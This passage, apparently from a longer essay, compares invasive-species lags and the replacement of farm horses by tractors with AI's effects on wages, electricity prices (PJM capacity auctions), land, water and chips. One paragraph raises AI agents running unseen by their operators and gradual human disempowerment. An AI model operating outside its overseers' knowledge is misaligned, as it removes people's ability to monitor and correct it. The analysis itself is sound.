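Steady growth is a poor explanation for the Mendota outbreak if the spines in the mud are as old as they seem. A population growing steadily from one animal in 1994 to the detection limit in 2009 would have doubled about twice a year. At that rate it would have taken over four more years to peak, but it peaked within months. Fast, steady growth is harder to rule out, though, if the water fleas arrived only in 2008.

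#### Too few to thrive

Some populations do worse when they are small, because animals can't find mates, hunt together or defend themselves. This is an Allee effect, after the American ecologist Warder Clyde Allee. Hawks, in *Why do some invasive species start to succeed only after a delay?*, notes that ecologists have proposed it as a cause of lags. If the effect is strong, the population shrinks whenever it is below a threshold density. A simple equation for this is:

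dN/dt = rN(N/A − 1)(1 − N/K)

Here N is the population, A is the threshold, K is the carrying capacity and r sets how fast the population changes. When N is less than A, the first bracket is negative, so the population declines. When N is between A and K, both brackets are positive, so the population grows.

Suppose A is 100, K is 10,000 and r is 0.1 per year. A group of 90 dies out, while a group of 110 grows by only about 1% a year at first and takes 17 years to reach 200. It reaches 1,000 six years later, and 9,000 less than two years after that. Growth speeds up even though neither the environment nor the animals have changed.

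A strong Allee effect can't by itself keep a population just below the threshold for decades, because it would die out. New arrivals would have to keep replacing the losses until one year enough came at once to push the population over the threshold. A shortage of mates matters less for spiny water fleas than for most animals, because females clone themselves for much of the year and need males only to make resting eggs.

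#### A change in the environment

One cool summer set off the outbreak in Mendota, but a gradual change can also cause a sudden outbreak if it crosses a threshold. Cordgrass stayed scarce on the German island of Sylt for about 15 years, then spread, apparently because spring temperatures had risen past the minimum it needs to germinate and grow.

The arrival of another species can also trigger an outbreak. Spear and colleagues describe Asian fig trees planted in Florida that could not reproduce because no local wasp pollinated them. Decades later, people accidentally introduced the right wasps, and the figs began to spread. On Macquarie Island, south of Australia, cats did little damage to native birds for 60 years. Then people brought rabbits, which fed a larger cat population, and two native bird species disappeared.

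Removing a restraint can have the same effect. On Santa Cruz Island, off California, livestock had kept introduced fennel scarce for more than a century. When people removed the animals, fennel took over.

#### Evolution of the newcomer

A new variant can grow unnoticed inside a population that seems stable. For example, a population of 10,000 weeds might hold steady while the descendants of one mutant double every year because they tolerate the local winters. After ten years there would be 1,024 mutants, and the total would have risen by only about 10%. Four years later there would be more than 16,000 mutants, and the total would have more than doubled. Kelly and colleagues list new genotypes among the possible causes of lags, but evolution is hard to demonstrate afterwards because people rarely keep the early generations for comparison.

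### Telling the causes apart

The four causes predict different changes in the doubling time, and different data would help to identify each one:

| Cause | Doubling time | Useful data |
|---|---|---|
| Steady growth | Stays the same until crowding begins | Counts from before the outbreak, from stored samples or traces of DNA |
| Allee effect | Shortens as numbers rise above the threshold | Releases of different sizes in similar places, to see whether only the large ones succeed |
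| Change in the environment | Shortens when conditions change, even if numbers are still low | Growth in similar places where conditions did and did not change |
| Evolution | Shortens as a new variant spreads | Early and late generations raised side by side |

A graph of numbers over time is rarely enough to explain why a population's growth sped up. The cause could be an Allee effect, better weather, a new variant, or all three at once. Coutts, Helmstedt and Bennett (2018), in *Invasion lags*, warn against inferring the process behind a lag from its pattern. In plant records, a species can also seem to spread because more botanists have started looking for it.

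Better detection would help with all four. In a waterway near Chicago, researchers testing the water for DNA found Asian carp with less than one person-day of work. Crews who stunned fish with electric current needed 93 person-days to find one.

### When normal conditions return but the old lake does not

Hot summers returned to Madison right after the outbreak. July 2012 was the hottest since at least 1895, yet the water fleas did not fall back to their old numbers. This is an example of hysteresis, in which a change persists after its cause is reversed.

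The likely reason is that the cool summer of 2009 left so many eggs in the mud that the population could recover from several bad years. In Walsh and colleagues' model, it takes three or four summers in a row, each 3°C hotter than average, to push the population back below the detection limit. A cool summer afterwards adds about another year.

Hysteresis can be stronger than this. In the Allee example above, slightly more than 100 animals are enough to start an invasion. Once the population has reached 10,000, people would have to remove more than 9,900 to end it, although 90 animals would have died out on their own under the same conditions. It isn't clear that Mendota has two stable levels of this kind. Walsh and colleagues' model leaves out crowding, and average summers keep the stock of eggs near its existing level, whether high or low.

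Because of hysteresis, preventing an outbreak does more good than an equal effort to reverse one. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2017) cites Mendota as a reason to keep lakes healthy, since some may already contain invaders that could multiply under the right conditions.

### A quiet record is weak evidence of safety

Crooks (2005), in *Lag times and exotic species*, argues that people should assume any invader could do harm, because long periods of consistent behaviour "can be poor predictors" of what it will do later. The warning is sensible, but years without harm are still evidence of lower risk. Suppose that 20 of every 100 established plant species eventually become harmful, and that 7 of those 20 do so only after more than ten years. After ten years, 13 species have already become harmful. Of the remaining 87, 7 eventually will, so the risk for each has fallen from 20% to about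 8%, which is much lower but which few people would call safe.

A record of low numbers is less useful if nobody looked carefully or if they looked at the wrong thing. A population can be small and still be growing fast. *Lag-phases in alien plant invasions* (2010) warns that plants that seem rare but spread quickly may become "tomorrow's noxious weeds". In Lake Mendota, the number of eggs in the mud would have predicted the next few years better than the number of animals in the water.

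For AI, the quantity growing unseen or nearing a threshold might be the number of agents running without their operators' knowledge. It might also be the amount of essential work that people can no longer do themselves, which is one way gradual disempowerment could advance. A low count of harmful incidents would reveal little about either. If the quantity is growing steadily, its doubling time shows how long people have to respond. If there is a threshold, as in some models of AI populations, people also need to know how close it is, which they can't learn from a smooth record up to now.

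## Farm horses replaced by tractors, and the case of human workers

American farms had 26.7 million horses and mules in 1918 and fewer than 3 million in 1960, because tractors had taken over their work. Tractors don't eat oats, so they hardly competed with horses in the way Gause's test-tube species did with each other. Horses still lost their resource niche, because their owners had no reason to keep feeding animals whose work was no longer worth the cost of their upkeep. Economists have long asked whether machines could do the same to human workers.

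### From 26.7 million horses to under 3 million

A mature farm horse ate the crop from about three acres a year. *Reshaping the Landscape* (Olmstead and Rhode, 2001) reports that feed for horses and mules took 93 million acres of American cropland at its peak in 1915, of which 14 million fed animals in cities and mines. Farm animals also grazed about 80 million acres of pasture. By 1960 feed took only 5 million acres of cropland. Farmers used the freed cropland to grow food and fibre for people, and put dairy cows and beef cattle on most of the old pasture.

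Horses disappeared from cities first. The United States had 3.45 million horses off farms in 1910 and 380,000 in 1925. The decline on farms took about four decades, partly because early tractors could plough but were too clumsy to weed between rows of growing corn. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* quotes a 1915 tractor sales booklet that assured farmers that "some horses will always have to be kept" for light jobs. In 1924 manufacturers introduced a tractor that could work between the rows, and in 1932 they introduced rubber tyres, which made tractors useful for hauling. By the early 1940s most farms no longer needed horses.

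In 1940, tractors already supplied about 65% of the pulling power on American farms, although 53% of farms still had horses or mules and no tractor, and fewer than 5% had a tractor and no animals. The larger farms had bought tractors first, so counting farms would have made horses look more secure than they were.

### Why breeders stopped raising horses

A farmer had reason to keep a horse if its work was worth more than the cost of its feed and care. Feed remained plentiful as tractors spread, and hay became cheaper, partly because tractors freed so much land. The real price of a grown horse also fell by more than half between 1915 and 1925. Cheap horses and cheap feed kept horse-drawn farming competitive for a while, which is why many historians found little difference in cost between horses and tractors.

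Breeders reacted long before most farmers gave up their horses. Olmstead and Rhode studied the ratio of a grown horse's price to the cost of raising one. Suppose, with invented prices, that raising a colt costs $150 and a grown horse sells for $100. A farmer who already owns a horse will keep using it as long as its work is worth more than its feed, but nobody will raise another one to sell. In the historical data, a lasting 10% fall in the ratio reduced the proportion of colts in the population by about 7% to 9%. By 1931, according to the US Department of Agriculture, breeders were producing only half of the 1.3 million colts needed each year to maintain the population.

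The average age of the remaining animals rose from about 9 years in 1923 to more than 12.5 in 1935. Many farmers were fond of their horses and kept them after buying a tractor. Of the 314,000 horses and mules that disappeared from farms in 1940, only 19,000 went to federally inspected slaughterhouses. Horses declined mainly because farmers didn't replace the ones that died. Red squirrels declined in a similar way in English woods where the adults survived but few young ones settled.

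For human workers, training is the closest equivalent to breeding. If pay for radiologists fell too low to repay ten years of study, existing radiologists might keep working, but few students would start training. Employment in the profession could therefore stay high for years after the supply of new trainees had dwindled.

### Leontief's comparison, and the farm workers who found other jobs

The economist Wassily Leontief made the comparison between horses and workers famous. The LessWrong writer Tim H dates it to 1966. In an article based on testimony to Congress, Leontief (1979) used horses to show an oddity in measuring productivity as output per worker. If the harvest stays the same while tractors replace horses, the harvest per horse rises, so the horses seem to become more productive until the last one leaves. Leontief (1983), in *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and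 Unemployment*, predicted that the human role in production would shrink "just as the role of horses in agricultural production decreased".

Tractors also displaced people. Olmstead and Rhode estimate that by 1960 tractors had reduced the need for farm labour by the equivalent of at least 1.7 million workers, including some who had looked after horses. But the economic historian William White describes how people who left farming found work in factories, services and other rural jobs. He estimates that the United States would have been almost 10% poorer in 1955 without the tractor.

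Farm workers fared better than horses because they could learn other jobs. Horses could do little except pull and carry, and engines took over both. The comparison applies to people only if AI can also do the jobs that displaced workers would move into. So far there have been plenty of those jobs, and the median American earned about 50% more in 2022 than in 1974, after inflation. That record counts against Leontief's comparison of workers to horses, but horses also stayed in demand through a century of canals and railways before engines replaced them.

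### Comparative advantage and scarce compute

The economics writer Noah Smith (2024) argues in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* that people might keep well-paid jobs even if AI became better than them at everything. He bases this on comparative advantage, the principle that producers should specialise in the work they give up the least to do.

Smith gives the example of an hour-long medical appointment. An AI doctor using a certain amount of compute produces $1,000 of value, while a human doctor produces $200. But the same compute would produce $2,000 in electrical engineering. Using it for the appointment would waste $1,000, so the AI should do the engineering and the human should see the patient, for a total of $2,200.

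This argument holds only if something limits AI without also limiting people. With unlimited compute, AI could both do the engineering and see the patient. Smith replies that compute will always be finite, and that a richer society will keep finding valuable new uses for it. Econlib, an economics website, adds that chips are approaching physical limits and that transistor density can increase only about 140-fold. But that is still a lot, and companies can also build more chips.

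Comparative advantage gives everyone something useful to do, but it doesn't guarantee a living wage. In Smith's example, a fifth of the compute would do $200 worth of doctoring. If the compute costs $2,000 in total, that fifth costs $400, so the human doctor is cheaper. If the total falls to $500, AI can do the same work for $100, and the human doctor can't charge more than that. She still has a comparative advantage in medicine, but her income has at least halved.

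Smith accepts that horses had a comparative advantage too, in pulling things. He argues that they lost because people had better uses for the resources horses required, especially urban land and the time it took to look after them. (He also writes that owners sent them to the glue factory, which was uncommon for farm horses before the late 1940s.)

Smith grants a similar exception for people and AI, because both need energy. If companies could make more compute simply by using more energy, AI's owners might bid up the price of energy until other people couldn't afford fuel or even food. He thinks this is unlikely, because governments would probably step in and because chip production has other bottlenecks. The cost of a chip factory has roughly doubled every four years, while energy prices have changed little.

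When Smith reposted the essay in 2026 on his newsletter, Noahpinion, he put the exception first. The economic danger, he now writes, is that AI will "gobble up all the land and energy", and he wants laws to stop data centres taking too much of either.

### Wages and the cost of compute

Pascual Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, works out what would happen to wages if AI could do all economically valuable work and compute kept growing. In his model, people and computers can both do each kind of work:

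X = L + Q/α

X is the amount of work done, L is the amount people do, Q is the compute used, and α is the compute needed to match one unit of human work. Once there is enough compute for AI to do everything essential to growth, a worker's wage approaches:

W = A × α

A is the value that a unit of compute produces. Suppose AI needs 5 units of compute to match an hour of an electrician's work, and each unit could produce $4 of value elsewhere. An hour of her work saves $20 of compute, so she earns $20. She could not charge $30, because an employer would use AI instead.

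Restrepo distinguishes essential "bottleneck" work, such as producing food and energy, from "supplementary" work, without which the economy could still grow. In his account, AI eventually does some of every kind of bottleneck work. Hospitality, crafts and live performance might stay entirely human, and he suggested that much of today's work may never be important enough to automate (Fortune, 2026). The reassurance is limited, because people keep these jobs by earning less than it would cost to replace them with compute.

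Labour's share of total income falls towards zero in this model even if nobody's wage falls. If computers have 99 times the capacity of all human workers, measured in compute, wages make up at most 1% of total income. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations per second and that all computers could eventually perform 10⁵⁴. Eight billion brains at the upper figure would perform about 10²⁸, or one part in 10²⁶ of what the computers could perform.

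Restrepo argues that total wages would still be at least as high as in an economy without AI. If workers moved to a zone with no AI and produced things as before, they would earn their old wages, so in a competitive economy they must earn at least as much outside the zone. But this assumes that labour and compute are the only scarce inputs. If the workers in the zone also need land and energy, they have to compete with the AI economy for them.

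Restrepo answers that AI would help to expand the supply of land and energy, and that wages plus the income from such inputs would still rise. He notes that people own those inputs, just as they own their labour. But someone who rents her home and owns no shares would pay the higher prices without receiving the extra income. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) respond to Restrepo in *Discussion*, where they raise the problem of scarce materials, space and energy. They also point out that he compares full automation with no automation, which doesn't show that workers would gain from this point on.

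The transition from human workers to AI could be gradual or abrupt. If compute is scarce, companies automate each task only when it becomes affordable, so workers have time to move to other work. If compute is plentiful and automation only requires a better algorithm, wages can drop as soon as someone finds one.

Wages may also fail to adjust. In *Displacement Is Endogenous*, Fofanah (2026) simulated a job market with 300 people, 25 firms and AI systems that apply for the same jobs. Unemployment rose by 4.1 percentage points when AI cost 70% of a human wage and by 9.2 points when it cost the same as a person. The rise was smaller with cheaper AI because firms expanded and created jobs that people could also fill. The effect nearly vanished when lower prices brought firms many more customers. The simulation keeps wages fixed, so it can't test Smith's argument, which relies on wages adjusting,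 but it shows how AI could displace workers without being cheaper than they are.

### An hour of work for ten cents

Suppose an AI system can do an hour of someone's work with 1 kilowatt-hour of electricity at $0.10, and chips are so plentiful that they add almost nothing to the cost. An employer who only wants the work done would pay a person no more than 10 cents for that hour. A ten-hour day would earn the worker at most $1, and even working all 24 hours would earn less than the World Bank's extreme poverty line of $3 a day.

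Chips are expensive now, which protects wages. If running the AI cost $2 an hour, mostly for chips, a person could earn up to $20 in ten hours. Smith's argument relies on this kind of gap between the cost of compute and the cost of energy. If there were many more chip factories, the gap would shrink and the limit on the wage would fall towards 10 cents.

More expensive electricity would raise that limit without necessarily helping the worker. Suppose it takes 20 kilowatt-hours a day to supply her with food, clean water and heating, and her ten hours of work save an employer 10 kilowatt-hours. At $0.10 per kilowatt-hour, she earns $1 a day and needs $2. At $1 per kilowatt-hour, she earns $10 and needs $20. If energy is the only scarce input, she can live on her wages only if her work saves at least as much energy each day as it takes to supply her needs.

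The example describes someone with no savings or pension, and nothing to sell except work that AI can also do. Very few people would be in this position while robots were expensive, or while customers would pay extra for a human nurse or musician.

### Bidding for energy and land

In Tilman's flasks, the species with the lowest R* won because it could live on a concentration of silicate that starved the other. In a market, the buyer who can pay the highest price has the advantage. A data centre can pay up to what it earns from a kilowatt-hour after its other costs. A household can pay up to the money it has for electricity divided by the number of kilowatt-hours it needs.

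Suppose a data centre can afford 50 cents per kilowatt-hour, while a household that needs 10 kilowatt-hours a day can afford only $3 a day, or 30 cents per kilowatt-hour. If the electricity supply is fixed, AI companies can profitably add servers until the price approaches 50 cents. Once the price passes 30 cents, the household has to use less than it needs. But if power companies can build enough new plants to supply electricity at 8 cents, the price may never reach 30 cents. The price the data centre can afford could also fall, because each extra server is likely to do less valuable work than the last.

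A transfer of money can change a household's limit, unlike a diatom's. With another $2 a day, the household in the example could match the data centre's 50 cents.

Hay became cheaper, but the value of a horse's work fell even faster, so farmers could no longer justify paying the market price for feed. By contrast, human workers could face lower wages and higher energy prices at the same time.

Market competition has taken resources from people before. Smith notes that agribusiness uses most of the Colorado River's water, which sometimes leaves nearby households short. Growing cash crops for export is also thought to have worsened a famine that killed millions in India in the late 1800s. In both cases the resources went to richer buyers far away.

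Anton Korinek (2018), in *Humans, AIAs, and the Return of Malthus*, models humans and AI agents as two populations that share land and energy in fixed supply. The size of each population in the next period is:

L′ = G(x) × L

L is a population's present size, x is what each member consumes, and G(x) is the growth factor this consumption allows. The population holds steady when G(x) is 1. If scarcity lowers G(x) below 1 for humans but not for machines, whose G(x) is still above 1, the human population shrinks as the machine population grows. The title refers to Thomas Malthus, who argued in 1798 that a population tends to grow until its members have barely enough to live on. In this model, a growing machine population could push people down to that level even if the human population were not growing.

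Korinek and Stiglitz (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, also consider whether superhuman AI could lead to a "Malthusian destiny" for humanity, and how to prevent it. They find that, under plausible conditions, a government could use taxes that don't discourage production to compensate the people who lose out. A land tax is the standard example, because it doesn't reduce the supply of land. If AI companies tripled the rent on land near power stations, the government could tax the increase and pay it out to households.

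### Customers, property and votes

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) shows why competition could lead companies to keep replacing workers even when this ruins their own markets. Suppose a worker earns $100 and AI can do the same job for $30. Replacing her saves her employer $70, but she then spends $35 less on what the industry sells. If ten similar firms share that loss, her employer loses only $3.50. Each firm therefore automates more than it would if the firms decided together, and all of them can end up with lower profits.

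In this model, a universal basic income raises living standards but does not change the incentive to automate. Only a tax on each automated task fully corrects that incentive. This is consistent with Korinek and Stiglitz, who are concerned with compensating the people who lose. The model deliberately leaves out much of the economy, and its basic version leaves out what owners spend from their profits. It still weakens the idea that companies' need for customers would protect workers.

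The main objection to comparing people with horses is that people can own property, vote and levy taxes. When a horse's work lost value, its owner could use its pasture for cattle. But an unemployed clerk may own a house, receive a pension and vote for a party that promises to tax AI companies. If AI made the economy ten times larger, a tenth of its output could give everyone today's average income, though that income would buy less if land and energy had become much more expensive.

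Jan Kulveit and colleagues reply in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that these protections rest partly on the need for human labour. Governments depend on people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in armies, so they have reasons to keep people reasonably content. Companies need employees and customers. If AI replaced people in these roles, a strike would no longer stop production, and a government could collect most of its revenue from a few AI companies. Citizens might still vote, but officials would have less reason to listen to them.

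Kulveit and colleagues also argue that when people lose influence in one part of society, this can cause them to lose it in others. A rich AI company might pay for lobbying and political advertising, win favorable laws, and grow richer. Thompson and colleagues worry similarly about the shareholders of AI companies. This could all happen without an AI system disobeying anyone. Scientific American describes companies owned by humans but run by machines as the most likely source of immediate danger, because the owners would supply the desire to dominate.

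Oil-rich states are a partial precedent. Governments funded by oil depend less on their citizens' taxes, and many of them are authoritarian. But Norway was already a stable democracy when it found large oil reserves in 1969, and it has remained one. It saves much of its oil income in a public fund. Strong institutions can therefore survive when a government comes to depend less on taxes from ordinary work. But Norway still needs Norwegians as teachers, police officers and soldiers, so it hasn't faced the situation that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

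Pensioners are another counterexample, since they keep their rights and incomes after they stop working. They vote in large numbers, and younger workers support pensions partly because they expect to need them later. If nobody worked, the young would still expect to grow old, but taxes on wages could no longer pay for pensions. The money would have to come from AI companies or their owners, who might resist paying.

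Perhaps the best answer to Kulveit and colleagues is that if AI takes over people's jobs, it could also take over the work of upholding their rights. A tax office run by AI could keep collecting taxes and paying pensions without needing anything from the pensioners, as long as it reliably followed the law and elected governments kept control of it. If a small group controlled it instead, that group could use it to cut off payments without persuading thousands of officials to cooperate.

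Broad ownership would give people an income that does not depend on anyone needing their work. Restrepo suggests treating compute as a public resource, like land, and sharing out what it earns. If households owned part of the AI economy, its growth would make energy more expensive but would also help them pay for it. Scientific American instead recommends that people try to stay economically relevant. That may be harder, because in Restrepo's model a person can stay useful only by accepting a wage no higher than the cost of the compute that could replace her.

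Affection has protected horses to some extent. The United States had 5.3 million horses in 1999, almost all kept for recreation, and more lived on farms than in 1960. But their owners decide how many horses there are and how they live. People could likewise survive in comfort because AI systems or their owners were fond of them, and still have no say in how much land or energy they received.

No society has yet had to protect a whole population whose work it did not need, so the examples of pensioners and Norway cannot settle whether one would. The horse's fate is far from inevitable for people, but they would find it easier to win part-ownership of compute, or a guaranteed supply of electricity, while employers and governments still depend on their work.

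## Data centres competing for electricity, land, water and memory chips

Companies are building data centres for AI so fast that it is now affecting household electricity bills and phone prices. When a large new buyer enters a market, other buyers may use less, which is the plainest form of displacement. They may instead use as much but pay more, leaving less money for everything else. Or suppliers may expand enough that nobody else loses anything.

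Official figures usually cover all data centres, including those that stream films and process card payments, so they overstate how much AI consumes. AI does, however, account for much of the growth.

### A small share of the world's electricity

Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, 17% more than in 2024, according to *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* by the International Energy Agency (IEA). Consumption by AI-focused data centres grew by 50%. The IEA expects total consumption to grow by about 14% a year, reaching about 950 TWh in 2030, or around 3% of world demand. It expects consumption by AI-focused centres to grow by about 25% a year, tripling over the same period.

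The world used 28,600 TWh of electricity in 2025, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate through 2027*, so data centres' share was about 1.7%. As supply grew, world consumption rose by 3% that year, or roughly 830 TWh. Data centres took about 70 TWh of the increase, and most of it, some 760 TWh, went to other users.

Data centres' electricity use has kept rising even as AI has become more efficient. The IEA estimates that the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold each year, and a simple text query now typically uses less electricity than a television running for the same time. But generating video or running an agent can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple query, and far more people now use AI. Efficiency also lets AI companies bid more for electricity, because a machine that does more with each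 kilowatt-hour can earn more from it.

Shortages of grid connections, equipment and chips at present limit the largest technology companies more than money does. These companies invested more than $400 billion in 2025, and the IEA expects them to invest 75% more in 2026. Some American developers plan to avoid the wait for a grid connection by building their own gas-fired power stations. Such stations could supply 15 to 27 gigawatts (GW) worldwide by 2030. The data centres they power take no electricity from the grid, but still compete for gas and turbines. Turbine orders rose by 70% in 2025, and utilities that need turbines to supply towns have to join the same queue.

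### What a capacity auction buys

World averages can hide local shortages. The best-documented shortage is on PJM Interconnection's grid, which serves 67 million people in 13 eastern and midwestern states and Washington, DC. The grid covers northern Virginia, which has more data centres than anywhere else in the world.

A grid has to meet demand on the hottest afternoon and the coldest morning of the year. Some power stations are needed on only a few such days and couldn't stay open by selling electricity alone. PJM therefore pays owners to have their plants available, on top of what they earn for the power. It forecasts the peak, adds a reserve, and holds an auction, normally about three years ahead. Owners offer their capacity at the lowest payment they will accept. PJM takes the cheapest offers first and pays all the accepted plants the price of the last offer it needs. Utilities and other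 suppliers cover these payments and pass the cost on to customers.

Every plant receives the price of the highest accepted offer, so a little extra demand can raise everyone's bills a lot. Suppose a small grid needs 100 megawatts (MW) and the highest accepted offer is $60 per megawatt per day. The bill is $6,000 a day. A data centre then adds 5 MW of demand, and the only remaining offer is $200. All 105 MW now cost $200 each, or $21,000 a day. The data centre pays $1,000 of this, while the other customers' bill rises from $6,000 to $20,000 for the same capacity.

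### Eleven auctions and an elevenfold price rise

The prices and total costs below come from PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026). A delivery year runs from June to May. The last column shows how much data centres added to the total cost, as estimated by Monitoring Analytics, the independent company that monitors PJM's markets.

| Delivery year | Price per MW per day | Total cost | Added by data centres |
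|---|---|---|---|
| 2018/19 | $164.77 | $10.9bn | no estimate |
| 2019/20 | $100.00 | $7.0bn | no estimate |
| 2020/21 | $76.53 | $7.0bn | no estimate |
| 2021/22 | $140.00 | $9.3bn | no estimate |
| 2022/23 | $50.00 | $3.9bn | no estimate |
| 2023/24 | $34.13 | $2.2bn | no estimate |
| 2024/25 | $28.92 | $2.2bn | no estimate |
| 2025/26 | $269.92 | $14.7bn | $9.3bn |
| 2026/27 | $329.17 | $16.1bn | $7.3bn |
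| 2027/28 | $333.44 | $16.4bn | $6.5bn |
| 2028/29 | $325.00 | $16.4bn | $6.3bn |

Joseph Bowring, the president of Monitoring Analytics, told the trade publication Utility Dive that data centres were responsible for $29.4 billion over the last four auctions, or 46% of the total. This is how much they raised the bill for all customers, like the extra $15,000 a day in the small-grid example, and it is much more than the data centres themselves pay.

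Data centres account for only part of the jump. Without the $9.3 billion, the 2025/26 auction would still have cost about $5.4 billion, more than twice the previous year's total. PJM had also changed how it rates the reliability of power stations, and the auction included a large Virginia utility that had previously arranged its own capacity.

Utility Dive reports that about $6.2 billion of the $6.5 billion in added cost for 2027/28 was for data centres that companies had not yet built. In a market that buys years ahead, a forecast of demand can by itself raise the price, even if it is wrong. In Gause's tubes, by contrast, a protozoan had to be present to take another's food.

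High prices are meant to attract new power stations, but so far they have attracted few. The July 2026 auction secured only 525 MW from new plants and upgrades to old ones, and PJM ended up 6,831 MW short of its reliability requirement. Its reserve will be 14.7% instead of the intended 20%, which PJM (2026) says increases risk but will not necessarily cause blackouts. The State of New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026) explains that investors are wary because nobody knows how much electricity data centres will need, and because PJM keeps considering changes to the market. PJM also blames global supply-chain problems for an earlier shortfall.

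Politicians have limited the damage with a price cap, which PJM agreed with the states' governors and the federal regulator. When PJM reran the July auction without the cap, the price rose to $554.72 and the cost rose by $13.3 billion, but the auction secured only 77 MW more. Owners might have made different offers in an uncapped auction, and a cap can discourage investment in the long run. But supply was almost fixed two years before delivery, much like the daily dose of bacteria in Gause's experiments.

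PJM expects that demand from data centres could grow by 70 GW by 2038 (Howland, 2026, *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall*). That is nearly half of all the capacity it has secured for 2028/29.

### What households pay

The D.C. Office of the People's Counsel (2025), which represents electricity customers in Washington, estimated that the 2025/26 auction would add $10 a month, or 9%, to the average household bill there. The capacity price in Washington rose by $220.43 per megawatt per day, so $10 a month corresponds to about 1.5 kilowatts of capacity for each household:

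0.0015 MW × $220.43 × 30.4 days ≈ $10

Bills around Philadelphia rose by 10%, phased in from June 2025 to the end of 2026, according to WHYY's *Regional grid operator’s ‘auction’ will result in higher electricity bills*. Later increases were smaller because most of the price rise had already happened. PJM told Utility Dive that some customers' bills could rise by another 1.5% to 5% from June 2026. ComEd, the largest electricity utility in Illinois, expected a 2025 auction to add $2 to $3 a month to bills, according to Energy Connects' *AI Buildout Drives 76% Power Bill Jump on Largest US Grid*.

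Capacity is only one part of an electricity bill. Lapp (2026), Maryland's official advocate for utility customers, argues that data centres also raise the price of energy and the cost of power lines. He says that Maryland customers are bearing $2 billion of $22 billion in transmission costs, although the state has almost no data centres to share the expense. Howland (2026) reports in *Data center load made up 9% of PJM wholesale costs so far* that total wholesale costs in PJM rose by 46% to $56.7 billion in the part of 2026 the article covers.

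Data centres aren't the only reason for higher electricity bills. Bills have also risen in places with few data centres, because of fuel prices, storm damage, old power lines and other causes.

Whatever the mix of causes, households in PJM are paying more for electricity, but it is less clear whether they are using less. US electricity consumption should grow by close to 2% in 2026, with data centres and air conditioning among the main reasons, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks*. But national consumption can rise even if poor households cut back. In a US government survey of 2020, before the AI boom, about a fifth of households said they had cut back on necessities such as food or medicine to pay an energy bill. For them, another $10 a month can mean going without something, even if they use as much electricity as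 before.

### When extra demand makes electricity cheaper

More demand can also lower everyone's bills. Suppose a grid spends $1 billion a year on power stations and lines and sells 10 TWh, so each kilowatt-hour carries 10 cents of fixed costs. A data centre then buys another 2 TWh a year. If the existing plants and lines can supply it, the same $1 billion is spread over 12 TWh, and the fixed cost falls to 8.3 cents. If the grid has to spend another $400 million a year, the fixed cost rises to 11.7 cents. Other customers gain as long as the new spending stays below $200 million a year, or if the data centre pays anything above that.

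The IEA reached a similar conclusion, that data centres tend to lower electricity prices where a grid has spare capacity and raise them where supply is tight. Their steady demand makes better use of expensive equipment than demand that peaks for a few hours. But data centres are also built faster than power stations, and their operators often request bigger connections than they need at first.

In *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026), the consultancy E3 found no quantitative evidence that other customers had historically subsidised data centres. It concluded that load growth was one of many causes of higher rates, and that this growth could benefit other customers under the right rules. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consultancy Brattle similarly found in 2025 that states where demand grew fastest in the years up to 2024 tended to have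 smaller price increases.

These findings conflict with the market monitor's less than they seem to. They mostly describe years when many grids had spare capacity, which PJM no longer has, and an average over past years is a poor guide to a shortage that began with the 2025/26 auction.

Data centres can also pay for new supply. In 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy power for 20 years from a closed reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, and the owner started repairing it as a result. The reactor should add about 835 MW to PJM's grid. Amazon has contracted for power from the Susquehanna nuclear plant, which was already running. A deal like Amazon's commits existing electricity to one customer and leaves others to replace it, unless the money keeps open a plant that would have closed.

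### Land and water in northern Virginia

Data centres cover very little land. If each of the roughly 5,000 in the United States occupied 50 acres, they would cover about 0.01% of the country. If solar farms supplied all 950 TWh that the IEA expects data centres to use in 2030, the panels would cover 1.1 to 2.2 million hectares, an area equal to roughly 0.1% of the world's cropland. These figures give no reason to think AI is about to displace farming.

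Data centres do compete for land in Loudoun County, Virginia, west of Washington. The county has about 200 of them, with some four square kilometres of floor space. That equals only about 0.3% of the county's area, but developers all want the same flat sites near power lines and fibre-optic cables. One buyer paid $615 million for 97 acres, which is more than $6 million an acre and about a thousand times the average price of American cropland. Farmers could not match that price, and few house builders could.

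Residents also benefit from the taxes data centres pay. Virginia's legislative audit commission found in 2024 that data centres provided up to 31% of a locality's revenue, which can pay for schools or allow lower taxes on homes. But the people who benefit aren't always those who live beside the data centres, or the Marylanders who help pay for the power lines.

The concentration shows up most clearly in electricity. Data centres used about 4.4% of US electricity in 2023, but about a quarter of Virginia's.

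US data centres also use a small share of the country's water. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that they consumed about 17 billion gallons for cooling in 2023, an amount American farmers withdraw for irrigation in about three and a half hours. The power stations that supplied them consumed another 211 billion gallons, equal to less than two days of irrigation withdrawals. The laboratory expected the largest data centres alone to use 16 to 33 billion gallons a year for cooling by 2028.

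Data centres in northern Virginia's main cluster used at least 1.85 billion gallons of water in 2023, according to records the Financial Times obtained. That is almost two-thirds more than the 1.13 billion gallons they used in 2019, and about as much as 62,000 Americans use at home in a year. The region has more than two million people, so data centres have not caused a water shortage there. But they need the most water on hot days, when rivers are low and gardens are dry, and a utility has to build pipes and reservoirs large enough for those days.

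Average water use across data centres is also misleading. The Virginia commission found that most data centres used no more water than a large office building, while a few used far more.

### Memory chips and the price of a phone

Memory chips may be the clearest case of people both paying more and buying less. Every phone and computer needs DRAM, the memory that holds the data in use. AI processors use a faster, stacked type called high-bandwidth memory. Three companies, Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, make nearly all of both types and can use much of the same factory space for either.

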